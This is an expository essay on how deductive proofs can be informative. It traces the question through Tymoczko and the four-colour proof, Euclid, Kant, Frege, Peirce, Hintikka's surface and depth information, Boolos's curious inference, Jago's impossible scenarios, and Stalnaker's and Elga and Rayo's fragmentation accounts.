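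In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map on a plane can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof depended on checking nearly 2,000 configurations, which took a computer more than a thousand hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had been something a mathematician could *survey*, going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it was correct. Nobody had surveyed this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine.

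Paul Teller replied the following year that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. A derivation with no gaps shows that its conclusion follows, whether or not anyone can read it. This is again the distinction between implication and inference, and Teller seems right about the proof itself. Tymoczko's point still holds for people, since someone who accepts the theorem because a computer checked the cases has reasons that include facts about the computer.

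But Descartes's chain already raised this problem. By the end of a long proof, a mathematician no longer has the early steps in mind and relies on having gone through them. Roderick Chisholm concluded that her knowledge is then not purely a product of reason, because it depends partly on what she remembers, which she knows only from experience. Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing in the 1990s that memory merely preserves the earlier results. On his view, the mathematician does not use "I remember proving this" as a premise, any more than she uses "I am awake". If Burge is right, the length of a proof can make a mistake more likely without changing the kind of reason she has for believing the theorem.

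Most of the steps a computer carries out in a very long proof may be like the searcher's. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers from 1 upwards can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The problem can be stated entirely in propositional logic, because each such triple has only two requirements, that its numbers are not all red and that they are not all blue. A truth table would have 2^7825 rows, a number with 2,356 digits. Instead, the program divided the problem into about a million cases by supposing colours for some of the numbers, and searched each case for a contradiction. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, so no one will ever read all of it, although each step is as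 simple as supposing that the garage is locked.

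## Can a proof need things its premises never mention?

Every supposition in the proof about red and blue numbers concerns a number the problem mentions, just as the searcher's suppositions concerned her own garage. Many proofs in geometry also need objects that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to show that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, Euclid adds two lines that are not part of the triangle.

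### Two extra lines

Given a triangle ABC, Euclid extends the side BC beyond C to a point D and draws a line CE parallel to BA. The angle between CA and CE equals the triangle's angle at A because CA crosses both parallels. The angle between CE and CD equals the angle at B because BD crosses them too. These two angles and the triangle's angle at C together fill one side of the straight line BD, so the triangle's three angles add up to two right angles.

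The theorem does not mention D or E. Larese (2019), in *The Principle of Analyticity of Logic*, describes the six parts into which the ancient commentator Proclus divided a Euclidean proof. One of them, the preparation, adds the lines, points and circles the argument will need. The proof proper comes afterwards and may not add any more. In this example the proof proper is easy, and the hard part is thinking of the two lines.

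Kant used the same proof in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He called a judgment *analytic* if the concept of its subject already contains its predicate, as the concept of a body contains being extended in space. He called it *synthetic* if the predicate adds something. Kant thought that a philosopher who has only the concept of a figure enclosed by three straight lines could reflect on it indefinitely without finding out what the angles add up to. The geometer constructs a triangle, extends a side and reaches the result by inferences "always guided by intuition". By *intuition* Kant meant a representation of an individual thing, not the clear grasp of a truth that Descartes had in mind. Kant therefore considered the result synthetic, although nobody has to measure a triangle to know it. It holds for all triangles because the geometer relies on nothing about her figure except that it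 is a triangle.

Euclid's axioms guarantee the line CE, because he has already shown that one can draw a parallel to any line through any point outside it. A modern logician can also derive the theorem from a full set of axioms without a diagram. But the axioms guarantee infinitely many other lines as well, and nothing in them singles out the parallel to BA through C.

### Seeds and plants

The logician Gottlob Frege, who created the modern logic of "all" and "some" in 1879, agreed with Kant about geometry but not about arithmetic, which he hoped to derive from logic alone. Arithmetic teaches people a great deal, so he concluded that logic must be able to do so too. In his *Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he wrote that definitions contain the conclusions people draw from them as seeds contain plants, not as a house contains its beams.

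Frege blamed the poor reputation of logic on the usual way of forming concepts. Someone who defines a human being as a rational animal takes the region of animals and the region of rational things and marks where they overlap, so all the boundaries already existed. Frege instead started from a whole statement and let parts of it vary. In 2⁴ = 16, letting the 2 vary gives the concept "fourth root of 16", letting the 4 vary gives "logarithm of 16 to the base 2", and letting both the 2 and the 16 vary gives the relation between a number and its fourth power.

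Larese quotes Dummett's example of how such concepts make a deduction informative. Suppose that "x is between y and z in size" means that x is smaller than y but larger than z, or smaller than z but larger than y. Someone knows that Neptune is smaller than Jupiter but larger than Mars, or smaller than Mars but larger than Jupiter. To conclude that there is a body between Jupiter and Mars in size, she has to notice that this statement fits the definition, with Neptune in the place of x. The statement does have this pattern, so the inference is valid, but she could understand the statement without noticing the pattern.

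This explains how a person can know the premises without knowing the conclusion. But it gives no way to distinguish conclusions contained in their premises as a plant is in a seed from those contained as beams are in a house, or to measure how much a particular deduction adds.

### Experimenting on a diagram

Peirce distinguished two kinds of deduction, and called the distinction his "first real discovery" about mathematical procedure. In a *corollarial* deduction, a person only has to imagine the premises being true to see that the conclusion is true. For example, if the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles and one of them is a right angle, the other two add up to one right angle, and nobody needs an extra line to see this. In a *theorematic* deduction, the person has to experiment on what they have imagined, for example by adding something to it, and then draw the conclusion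 from the result. Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles is theorematic because it adds lines to the triangle.

Peirce thought that both kinds of deduction involve observing a diagram. He counted an equation or an array of letters as a diagram, just like a drawing, provided that its parts stand in the same relations as the things the premises describe. The reasoner constructs the diagram from the premises and then notices relations in it that she did not deliberately put there. This was how he explained why mathematics can be strictly deductive and yet surprise people as often as the observational sciences do.

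Whether a deduction is theorematic depends on what the reasoner starts with. A pupil who has already learned the theorem about the angles can use it as a premise, and many results that would otherwise need extra lines then become corollaries. Hintikka tried to measure how much a theorematic deduction has to add, which Peirce's distinction does not measure.

### Five points instead of three

Hintikka worked with *first-order logic*, which combines "and", "or", "if" and "not" with "all" and "some", and applies "all" and "some" only to individual things. In this logic, drawing Euclid's line corresponds to moving from a general statement, such as "every line has a parallel through every outside point", to a particular new individual, "call this one CE". Hintikka counted an argument as synthetic if it relates more individuals to each other than its premises and conclusion do.

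The *quantifier depth* of a statement is the length of its longest chain of quantifiers in which each falls within the scope of the one before. "Everyone admires someone" has a quantifier depth of 2, because "someone" falls within the scope of "everyone". "Everyone sings and everyone dances" has a quantifier depth of 1, because neither "everyone" falls within the scope of the other. Nested suppositions do not affect quantifier depth. Hintikka called the number of individuals a statement considers together, including those it names, its *degree*. "All men admire Buddha" has a quantifier depth of 1 but a degree of 2, because it considers Buddha together with each man in turn.

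Larese gives an example with points joined by coloured arrows.

1. Whenever a red arrow leads from one point to another, there is a point between them, with a green arrow leading to it and a green arrow leading on from it.
2. Whenever a green arrow leads from one point to another, there is a point between them in the same way, with blue arrows.
3. Ink spreads along blue arrows, so if a blue arrow starts from an inked point, the point at its other end is inked.

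It follows that ink also spreads along red arrows. Suppose a red arrow leads from an inked point *a* to a point *b*. The first premise gives a point *c* between them, with green arrows from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b*. The second premise gives a point *d* between *a* and *c* and a point *e* between *c* and *b*. Blue arrows lead from *a* to *d*, *c*, *e* and *b* in turn, so the ink reaches *b*. The argument involves five points together, while no premise has a degree above 3, so Larese classes it as synthetic.

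But another proof uses only three points at a time. If a green arrow leads from an inked point *a* to *c*, there is a point *d* between them, and the ink spreads along blue arrows from *a* to *d* and then to *c*. So ink spreads along green arrows. Likewise, if a red arrow leads from an inked point *a* to *b*, there is a point *c* between them, and the ink spreads along green arrows from *a* to *c* and then to *b*. In Hintikka's summary of Kant, a truth is synthetic if only synthetic arguments can establish it. By that test, the conclusion about red arrows is not synthetic.

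The second proof uses a *lemma*, an intermediate result that can be reused once proved. Larese's example goes back to one that the logician George Boolos published in 1984 to show how long proofs become without lemmas. If the arrows split ten times instead of twice, the first method needs 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1,025 points, while the second needs ten short proofs with three points each. The number of individuals in a proof is therefore a poor guide to how many the conclusion requires. Hintikka needed a more general theory to show that some inferences require extra individuals however one organises the proof.

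### Descriptions of possible worlds

Carnap's descriptions of possible worlds, like the results of the village census, list the properties of every individual. Hintikka objected that such a list requires a name for everything in the world, although part of the purpose of inquiry is to find out what individuals there are and how many. He instead limited the quantifier depth of the descriptions, so that a given set of properties and relations allows only finitely many complete descriptions, which he called *constituents*.

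If the only property is being red, there are two kinds of thing, red things and others. A world can contain both kinds, only red things, only other things, or nothing at all, which makes four constituents. With two properties, there are four kinds of thing and 2⁴ = 16 constituents. All of these are consistent, because the existence of one kind never conflicts with that of another.

Relations are more complicated. Suppose the only relation is admiring. At a quantifier depth of 2, we describe a person by whether she admires herself and what kinds of people there are relative to her. Another person may or may not admire her, be admired by her, and admire himself, so there are 8 kinds. Her description can include any selection of these, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, or 512 once we add whether she admires herself. A world can contain any selection of these 512 kinds of person, so there are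 2⁵¹² constituents, a number with 155 digits. At a quantifier depth of 3, the number of constituents is 2 to the power of 2^34,359,738,369.

Many constituents contradict themselves. Some do so openly, for example by describing a world where everyone admires themselves but one of these people is in the company of someone who doesn't. Hintikka called such constituents *trivially inconsistent*, because comparing their parts is enough to reject them. In others the parts fit together, but no world could match the whole. Later logicians compared these to an urn whose contents change between draws. To show that such a constituent is inconsistent, one replaces it with all the deeper constituents that add detail by bringing in one more individual, then strikes out those that openly contradict themselves. If any are left, one repeats this a level deeper. If the original constituent is inconsistent,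 one eventually reaches a level where none are left.

Hintikka turned this into a method of proof. To derive a conclusion, one lists the constituents that fit the premises and the constituents of the same quantifier depth that fit the conclusion, then strikes out the trivially inconsistent ones. If every constituent left on the premises' list is also on the conclusion's list, the conclusion follows. If not, one expands both lists by one more level of depth and tries again. The number of extra levels is the degree to which the inference is synthetic.

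### Surface and depth information

This gave Hintikka two measures of information, which both use Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formulas but give weight to different descriptions. *Depth information* gives weight only to consistent constituents. *Surface information*, at a given quantifier depth, gives weight to every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent. Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that a statement does not always directly reveal all the alternatives it excludes, because some apparent possibilities, which surface information takes into account, are eliminated only by inference.

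Suppose that eight constituents at some level have equal weight and none openly contradicts itself. The premises fit four of them, so their surface information is log₂(8/4) = 1 bit. The conclusion fits only three of those four, so at this level it seems to go beyond the premises. One level deeper, the fourth turns out to be inconsistent, and the conclusion now visibly follows. If we share the fourth's weight equally among the other seven, the premises fit three constituents out of seven, and their surface information rises to log₂(7/3), or about 1.22 bits.

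Surface information can also fall. If the premises had already excluded the constituent that dropped out, they would fit four of the remaining seven and have only 0.81 bits, because excluding an impossible description no longer adds to their information.

Depth information does not change in a deduction, as Hempel had said. Surface information can increase, and it approaches depth information as the constituents become deeper. This increase is the objective gain Hintikka was looking for. It does not depend on how tired or attentive a reasoner is, since the same constituents drop out at the same levels for everyone.

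Nobody can compute depth information in general, because that would require a method for identifying every inconsistent constituent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that first-order logic has no such method. Turing's argument uses the fact that first-order statements can describe each step of any computer program. A method that always determined what follows from such statements would therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, and Turing had shown that no method can do this. In Hintikka's terms, expanding an inconsistent constituent will eventually reveal a contradiction, but if none has appeared after a thousand levels, the constituent may be consistent or the contradiction may appear at a later level.

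Undecidability also settles the question that the coloured arrows left open. If no inference ever required going deeper than its premises and conclusion, one could settle any inference by listing the finitely many constituents at that depth and striking out those that openly contradict themselves. But Church and Turing proved that no method can settle every inference. So some inferences require extra individuals, and no general rule can set a limit in advance on how many.

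### What the theory leaves out

On Hintikka's theory, only some deductions yield surface information. When all the properties are one-place, such as being red, every constituent is consistent, so no deduction can rule one out. The same holds for propositional logic. The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson argued in 2008 that the theory therefore fails as an account of the information that deductions yield. His objection is hard to answer. On this measure, the searcher gains nothing by working out from her friends' two reports that the key is in the coat. The 200-terabyte proof about red and blue numbers also gave no one any surface information, because that problem belongs entirely to propositional logic. Larese asks whether this is still a scandal of deduction, though a smaller one.

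The measure is also difficult to use. With numbers like 2⁵¹² at a quantifier depth of 2, nobody could carry out Hintikka's method of proof even for quite simple statements. Sequoiah-Grayson replies on Hintikka's behalf that the method was only meant to measure how informative a deduction is, whatever proof people actually use. But Larese reports that the result also depends on the form of the statements involved, so one could make one inference count as more informative than another simply by adding irrelevant steps.

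Larese also doubts that the theory is as Kantian as Hintikka believed. Kant said that an intuition is singular and that it relates immediately to its object. Hintikka kept the first feature and treated the second as a consequence of it. The philosopher Charles Parsons thought this left out the role of space and time in Kant's account of mathematics. Kant's analytic-synthetic distinction applies to judgments, whereas Hintikka's applies primarily to methods of proof, and Larese finds no convincing passage in which Kant bases one on the other. Kant's best-known example of a synthetic judgment, 7 + 5 = 12, is analytic on Hintikka's definition. Kant also did not apply the distinction to logic at all. Larese thinks Hintikka took the idea that the simpler parts of logic are analytic from the logical empiricists he was attacking. These are good objections to Hintikka's reading of Kant, but they don't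 affect his argument from undecidability, which doesn't depend on Kant.

### Two kinds of depth

D'Agostino and Floridi's theory, by contrast, measures nested suppositions, or virtual information, but covers only propositional logic. Larese combined the two approaches in *depth-bounded first-order logics*. In these logics, a conclusion belongs to level (*k*, *q*) if one can derive it with at most *k* nested suppositions and at most *q* individuals beyond those needed to understand the premises and the conclusion.

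| Argument | Nested suppositions | Extra individuals |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's original argument about the key | 0 | 0 |
| The friends' two reports about the key | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured arrows without the lemma, starting from one red arrow and one inked point | 0 | 2 |

Larese keeps the two numbers separate because she thinks they represent different kinds of effort. She rejected several proposals for defining the second. One was to replace "everything" with a long "and" statement and "something" with a long "or" statement about a fixed list of individuals. Anyone reasoning about "something" might then have to suppose that it was the first individual on the list, then the second, and so on. People don't need these extra suppositions, because they can give the unknown thing a name and reason with that.

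In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D'Agostino and Larese present a later version that counts individuals more accurately. "Somebody sings and somebody dances" has a quantifier depth of 1, because neither "somebody" falls within the scope of the other. The later version counts two individuals, since the singer may not be the dancer and we need to think of both to understand the sentence. It also compares the individuals considered in a proof with those in its premises alone. "Everyone has a mother, so everyone has a mother who has a mother" is analytic for Hintikka, because the conclusion already mentions three people. In the later version it is synthetic, because the premise mentions only two and the reasoner has to introduce the third. Each level of this version has a mechanical test, although first-order logic as a whole has none.

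Combining the two numbers answers Sequoiah-Grayson's objection about coverage, since the friends' reports now have their own depth. But both numbers count only individuals and suppositions, whereas Frege thought deductions become fruitful through new concepts.

### A proof too long to write

In 1987, Boolos published an inference that shows how much difference a new concept can make. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets it out. Read as statements about the positive whole numbers, its premises are:

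1. f(*n*, 1) = 2
2. f(1, *x* + 1) = f(1, *x*) + 2
3. f(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = f(*n*, f(*n* + 1, *x*))
4. The number 1 has the property D.
5. If a number has the property D, so does the next number.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The inference is valid whatever the symbols stand for, but this reading makes it easy to follow. The first three premises define a function that grows extremely fast.

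| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *n* = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| *n* = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *n* = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of three twos is 2 to the power of 2², or 16, and a stack of four is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A stack of five has 19,729 digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number f(5, 5) is much larger than anything in the table.

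In first-order logic, the only way to show that f(5, 5) has the property D is in effect to start from 1 and apply the fifth premise repeatedly. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, explain that without lemmas the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5). First-order lemmas, which saved so many points in the example with the arrows, don't help enough. Boolos estimated that a proof in a standard system that allows them would still need at least f(4, 4) symbols, so no one could write it down. Yet every step along the chain is forced, so counting suppositions would not reveal any difficulty.

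The short proof uses sets of numbers, which the premises never mention. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, the next number. By the fourth and fifth premises, the numbers with the property D form an inductive set. Let N be the set of all numbers that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and it contains 5. Row *n* of the table is *safe* if f(*n*, *x*) is in N whenever *x* is in N.

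Every entry in row 1 is in N. The first entry is 2, which is in N, and each later entry is two more than the one before. The numbers *x* for which f(1, *x*) is in N therefore form an inductive set, and every inductive set includes all of N.

If row *n* is safe, so is row *n* + 1. Row *n* + 1 also starts with 2, and by the third premise we get each later entry by applying row *n* to the entry before it. Because row *n* is safe, each later entry is in N if the one before it is. So the numbers *x* for which f(*n* + 1, *x*) is in N again form an inductive set.

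So rows 2, 3, 4 and 5 are safe. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in N too. The proof can therefore conclude, without calculating f(5, 5), that it belongs to every inductive set, including the set of numbers with the property D.

This proof uses the principle of *comprehension*, which first-order logic lacks. The principle says that for any condition one can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. *Second-order logic* includes it and can therefore talk about "every inductive set". Kurt Gödel had noticed in 1936 that stronger systems can shorten proofs without limit. However fast-growing a function f one chooses, some theorems of arithmetic that have a proof of length n in the stronger system need a proof longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

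People readily see that Boolos's inference is valid, so he concluded that no standard first-order system could be a good idealisation of how they recognise what follows from what, even when the premises and the conclusion are first-order. This seems right. Anyone who thinks "f(5, 5) is a whole number, and one can reach every whole number from 1 by adding 1 often enough" is relying on the idea of an inductive set, which first-order logic cannot express. But this does not show that people reason in second-order logic, since they might get the same idea from their experience of counting.

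Everyday inferences can raise a similar difficulty. If 100 people each live in exactly one house on a street of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that deriving this in first-order logic without using numbers or sets would probably take more than 100 million symbols, whereas a proof that compares the two numbers takes a few lines. Non-mathematicians find it just as obvious that if 20 people have 15 handouts, some of them will have to share. Ketland uses such cases against *nominalism*, the view that there are no numbers or sets. A nominalist presumably accepts that these inferences are valid but has no practical way of showing it without relying on things she believes do not exist.

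Her difficulty shows that accepting the short proof also means accepting comprehension, because the premises of Boolos's inference don't specify which sets exist. The axioms of geometry guarantee Euclid's parallel line, but the sets in the short proof come from a stronger logic.

Computers can check Boolos's short proof easily. Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, divides it into fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle verifies quickly. Finding the proof is harder. In 2022, Benzmüller and colleagues tried several automatic provers for higher-order logic, and none could solve the problem unaided. They then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the condition that f(*x*, *y*) belongs to every inductive set. With these, a prover called E found the short proof and discovered the lemmas itself, including the step from each row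 to the next.

By 1914, Frege had come to think that definitions are logically dispensable and matter only because people cannot keep every complicated meaning in mind at once. Boolos's proof supports the first claim, since it fills less than a page even without abbreviations. But the provers also needed the definitions to identify which of the infinitely many possible sets to consider.

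## What does a reasoner rule out on learning a proof?

Someone who follows Boolos's short proof learns that if his premises are true, f(5, 5) has the property D. If people learn by ruling out ways the world might be, she must have ruled something out. But there is no logically possible situation in which the premises are true and f(5, 5) lacks D. Perhaps she ruled out a logically impossible situation, or learned a fact about something other than numbers. Or perhaps learning a proof doesn't involve ruling anything out.

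### Knowing everything that follows

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Hintikka proposed that a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible situation that fits her information. Someone searching for a key knows it is not in the drawer if it isn't there in any of the possibilities she has left. Awkwardly, this means that anyone who knows A also knows everything A implies. If A implies B, then B is true in every situation in which A is true, so if A is true in every situation that fits her information, B is too. It also means that everyone knows all the logical truths, even people who have never thought about logic, because a logical truth is true in every possible situation.

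Carnap and Bar-Hillel attributed logical omniscience only to an ideal receiver, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Hintikka with first identifying it as a problem. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of first-year students who believe the axioms of arithmetic. On Hintikka's model, they also believe Fermat's last theorem, and so did Andrew Wiles while he was still trying to prove it. Replacing belief with degrees of belief doesn't help, because a conclusion can never be less probable than a premise that implies it. Anyone certain of the axioms would have to be certain of the theorem.

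A model of knowledge would be too permissive if it allowed people to know a statement without knowing anything that follows from it. Bjerring and Tang quote an example from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo: anyone who understands "and" would be irrational to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". A realistic model has to allow people to fail to recognize that Fermat's last theorem is true, but not to make this mistake about "and".

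### Impossible, but not obviously so

"It rarely rains in Cambridge" is informative because it rules out scenarios in which it often rains there. In *The Content of Deduction* (2011), the philosopher Mark Jago treats deductions the same way. He takes the content of a deduction to be the scenarios in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false, which a person rules out by working through it. If every scenario must be logically possible, a valid deduction has no content, so Jago thinks that some of the scenarios must be logically impossible.

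Impossible scenarios are easy to describe. Some logics, called *paraconsistent*, allow a statement to be both true and false. One of the searcher's friends said that the key was in the coat or the garage was locked, and the other said that the key was in the coat or the garage was not locked. In a scenario where the key is not in the coat and the garage is both locked and not locked, both reports are true but the conclusion that the key is in the coat is false. The searcher could be ruling out this scenario when she works out where the key is.

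Jago objects that a reasoner has no need to rule out a scenario in which a garage is both locked and not locked, because she never took it seriously. A few philosophers believe that some contradictions are true, but for anyone else such a garage is obviously impossible. If a scenario of this type makes no statement both true and false, it follows the truth tables, so the premises of a valid argument can't be true in it while the conclusion is false. Every scenario that could give a valid deduction some content therefore contains an open contradiction. The approach even makes it informative to infer "it is in the coat" from itself, since there is a scenario in which that statement is both true and false.

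In 1975, Hintikka and the logician Veikko Rantala tried to describe worlds whose contradictions are better hidden. They pictured a world as an urn from which two players take turns drawing individuals, one trying to make a statement true and the other trying to make it false. In logic, the statement "Somebody is taller than everybody, and nobody is taller than herself" is a contradiction, because "everybody" includes the tall person herself. But if the players don't return people to the urn, one player can draw the tallest person and the other then has to draw somebody else, so both halves of the statement come out true.

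An urn whose contents change gives different results from ordinary logic only for statements that need more than one draw. If the contents stay the same for the first *d* draws, the results match ordinary logic for every statement whose quantifier depth is at most *d*. Hintikka used *d* to represent a person's logical ability. Someone with an ability of 3 would rule out any urn that changes within the first three draws but might not rule out one that changes later.

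Jago shows that this model gives the wrong result for people who prove things. Suppose Anna proves a theorem, by skill rather than luck, and no statement in her proof has a quantifier depth above 3. Her ability must then be at least 3, so she never took seriously any urn that changes within three draws. The theorem is itself a statement in her proof, so its quantifier depth is at most 3, and it is true in all the remaining urns. The model therefore implies that Anna knew the theorem before she proved it.

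Urns also make no difference to statements without nested quantifiers, so on this account everyone is omniscient about them. Sequoiah-Grayson found the same gap in surface information, and it again makes the searcher's conclusion from her friends' reports uninformative. Jago remarks that first-year logic students struggle with more than nested quantifiers.

### A blurred boundary

Jago argues that these models draw a sharp line between informative and trivial deductions where there isn't one. Inferring A from "A and B" seems to give nobody any information, and someone who accepted "A and B" but not A would seem not to understand "and". But a proof consists entirely of steps like this. If no such step is informative, it seems that no proof can be informative either.

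Jago compares the problem to a row of colour samples that runs gradually from red to yellow. Neighbouring samples look the same, so if one is red, the next seems to be red as well, yet the last one is yellow. Decreeing that only the first 23 samples are red would not explain the word "red" as people use it. Jago thinks that "informative" is vague in the same way. Some deductions are clearly informative, some clearly are not, and for those in between the answer is indeterminate.

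His own scenarios are lists that mark some sentences as true and others as false, and they need not obey logic. To expose a list's contradiction, one applies the rules for "or", "if" and the other logical words until every branch contains a sentence marked both true and false. The size of the smallest such proof measures how hard the scenario is to refute.

For modus ponens, the list marks P and "if P, then Q" as true and Q as false. A conditional is true only if its first part is false or its second part is true, which gives two branches. P is both true and false in the first branch, and Q is both true and false in the second. Since one step exposes a contradiction in both branches, nobody who understands "if" could take the scenario seriously, so modus ponens has no content.

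In the scenario for the friends' reports, both reports are true and "the key is in the coat" is false. Splitting the first report leaves only the branch in which the garage is locked. Splitting the second leaves only the branch in which "the garage is not locked" is true. A third step handles the "not" and makes "the garage is locked" false, which contradicts the result of the first split. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

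| Argument | Steps needed to expose the contradiction |
|---|---|
| It is in the coat, so it is in the coat | 0 |
| Modus ponens | 1 |
| The friends' two reports | 3 |
| The searcher's original argument about the key | 5 |
| A chain of a thousand statements, each implying the next | 999 |

The original argument takes five steps, one for each of the two "not" premises, one for the conditional, and two for the list of three places. On Jago's measure it therefore ranks above the argument from the friends' reports, although D'Agostino and Floridi gave the original argument a depth of 0 and the friends' reports a depth of 1. They also gave the chain of a thousand statements a depth of 0, but it ranks far above both arguments on Jago's measure. The rankings differ because D'Agostino and Floridi count suppositions and Jago counts steps.

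Jago holds that if a reasoner could take one scenario seriously, she could also take seriously any scenario that needs at least as many steps to refute. He doesn't say how many steps a scenario must need before she could take it seriously. His model works whether there is no fact of the matter about the borderline cases, there is an exact number that nobody can know, or scenarios count to different degrees. The model also explains how a chain of trivial inferences can add up to an informative one. The steps from A to B and from B to C may each be too short to have any content, while the whole route from A to C is long enough.

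Jago allows a scenario to make "A and B" true when A is missing from the list, but not when A is marked false, because a single step would then expose the contradiction. So no scenario that a reasoner could take seriously makes "A and B" true and A false, which is Jago's answer to the worry that "and" has lost its meaning.

Francesco Berto and Jago used this measure again in *Impossible Worlds* (2019), calling the result a scenario's *rank*. Panahy (2023), in *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, accepts their general idea but objects that the rank depends only on logical form and ignores what the statements are about. Compare two arguments:

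- The garage is locked. If it is locked, the alarm is on. If the alarm is on, the light is off. If the light is off, the car is out. So the car is out.
- The garage is locked. If it is locked, then if it is locked, then if it is locked, the car is out. So the car is out.

Both arguments need three steps, but in the first, each step exposes a new contradiction, first about the garage, then about the alarm, and then about the light and the car. In the second, the first two steps and one branch of the third all expose the same contradiction, that the garage is both locked and not locked, so a reasoner who has already noticed it learns nothing from seeing it again.

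Panahy's remedy is to date each contradiction from the step at which it first appears. A deduction is then trivial if every step of its shortest proof exposes a contradiction that was already visible at the first step. This makes the second argument trivial and the first informative, which seems right. But the test for triviality is strict, since even two linked uses of modus ponens count as informative because the second exposes contradictions that the first did not. The boundary between trivial and informative deductions, which Jago left blurred, is now sharp and lies just beyond a single step.

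Panahy also extends the idea to "all" and "some". In the argument about coloured arrows, "ink spreads along blue arrows" is a single premise, but the proof uses it for four pairs of points. Showing that ink spreads along green arrows requires the premise for only two. According to Panahy, people fall short of logical omniscience partly because they can't know in advance which instances of a general statement a proof will need.

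Another weakness of rank is that Jago's rules do not include lemmas. He leaves them out because anything provable with lemmas is also provable without them, but the proof without them can be enormously longer, as in the arrows example. Rank may therefore greatly overstate how hard a contradiction is to find for someone who thinks of the right lemma.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible scenarios describe the reasoner's situation. Suppose he makes a chess move without realising that it allows an easy checkmate. On the view he is questioning, he considered possible a situation in which the move was safe, though no such situation could exist. He asks what that situation was like, and whether his opponent was unable to move a bishop in it. He finds no plausible answer, and concludes that he had the information but failed to access it. Jago could reply that a scenario is only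 a list of sentences, which can include "the move is safe" and leave out the bishop. This avoids the question, but ruling out an incomplete list of sentences is much less like ruling out a way the world might be.

### Learning what a sentence expresses

Bjerring and Tang explain that Robert Stalnaker avoided impossible scenarios because of his view of belief. He thinks a person believes it is raining if she is in a state that, under ideal conditions, she would be in only if, and because, it was raining. When P implies Q, any state that indicates P in this way also indicates Q. So Stalnaker identifies what a person believes with a set of possible worlds, and accepts that there is only one necessary truth, which is true in every possible world and which everybody believes.

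He then has to explain why people seem not to know much mathematics. His answer is that they don't know which sentences express the necessary truth. Whether "17 × 19 = 323" expresses a truth depends on our notation, since the symbols could have meant something else. Someone who does the multiplication therefore rules out the possible situations in which this string of symbols expresses a falsehood.

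This gives the reasoner something to exclude, but it seems to be the wrong thing. Bjerring and Tang report two objections. Jago pointed out that a chess player who overlooks a winning strategy doesn't lack knowledge of language. Hartry Field considered two people with impossible beliefs, one who thinks that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with compass and straightedge and one who thinks that a certain map needs more than four colours. The first will experiment with a compass and the second with coloured pencils. Field doubted that different attitudes to sentences could explain this difference in behaviour.

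Stalnaker himself described a further problem with his theory, that facts about sentences also follow from one another. Suppose the searcher knows that the sentences "the garage is not locked" and "if the garage is not locked, the key is not in the car" both express truths, and that modus ponens leads from true sentences to true ones. It follows that "the key is not in the car" expresses a truth, and on Stalnaker's theory she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Similarly, a logic student who knows that each axiom expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules preserve this, would know of every theorem that it expresses a necessary truth. Stalnaker remarked that he did not know this himself.

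### Information for one purpose and not another

His solution was that people's beliefs are *fragmented*. A person can be in several belief states at once, each guiding her behaviour in different circumstances. Each state, or fragment, is a set of possible worlds and includes everything that follows from the beliefs in it, but nothing makes her combine the fragments. If one includes A and another includes "if A, then B", she may never believe B.

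David Lewis reported that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three together. He relied on different ones in different situations, until he noticed the conflict and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) develop the idea that a person can have information for one purpose and not for another. Their first example is the telephone directory arranged by number instead of by name, which early hackers prized. It contains the same entries as an ordinary directory, but its user can immediately look up who has the number 545-3899, while someone with the ordinary directory would have to search hundreds of pages. Human memory can have the same limitation. When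 a man called Jack is asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when he is asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

Elga and Rayo also use the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who have to think about this already know how to spell "dreamt", and if told that it ends in "mt", they might well say they knew that. Elga and Rayo suggest that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. They represent a person's mind as a table listing the information available to her in each kind of situation, but they don't claim that the rows correspond to separate parts of the brain.

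On this view, a person who learns a proof can now use what she had already ruled out for other purposes, such as checking the individual steps. She had ruled out every possibility in which the sentence stating the theorem is false, and now she can do so when somebody asks about the theorem. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) adds a condition that limits how ignorant a person can be. She has a separate set of probabilities for each situation, and each set must respect whatever follows obviously from the sentences she is attending to. As her attention moves from some sentences to others, more of the logical consequences become available to her.

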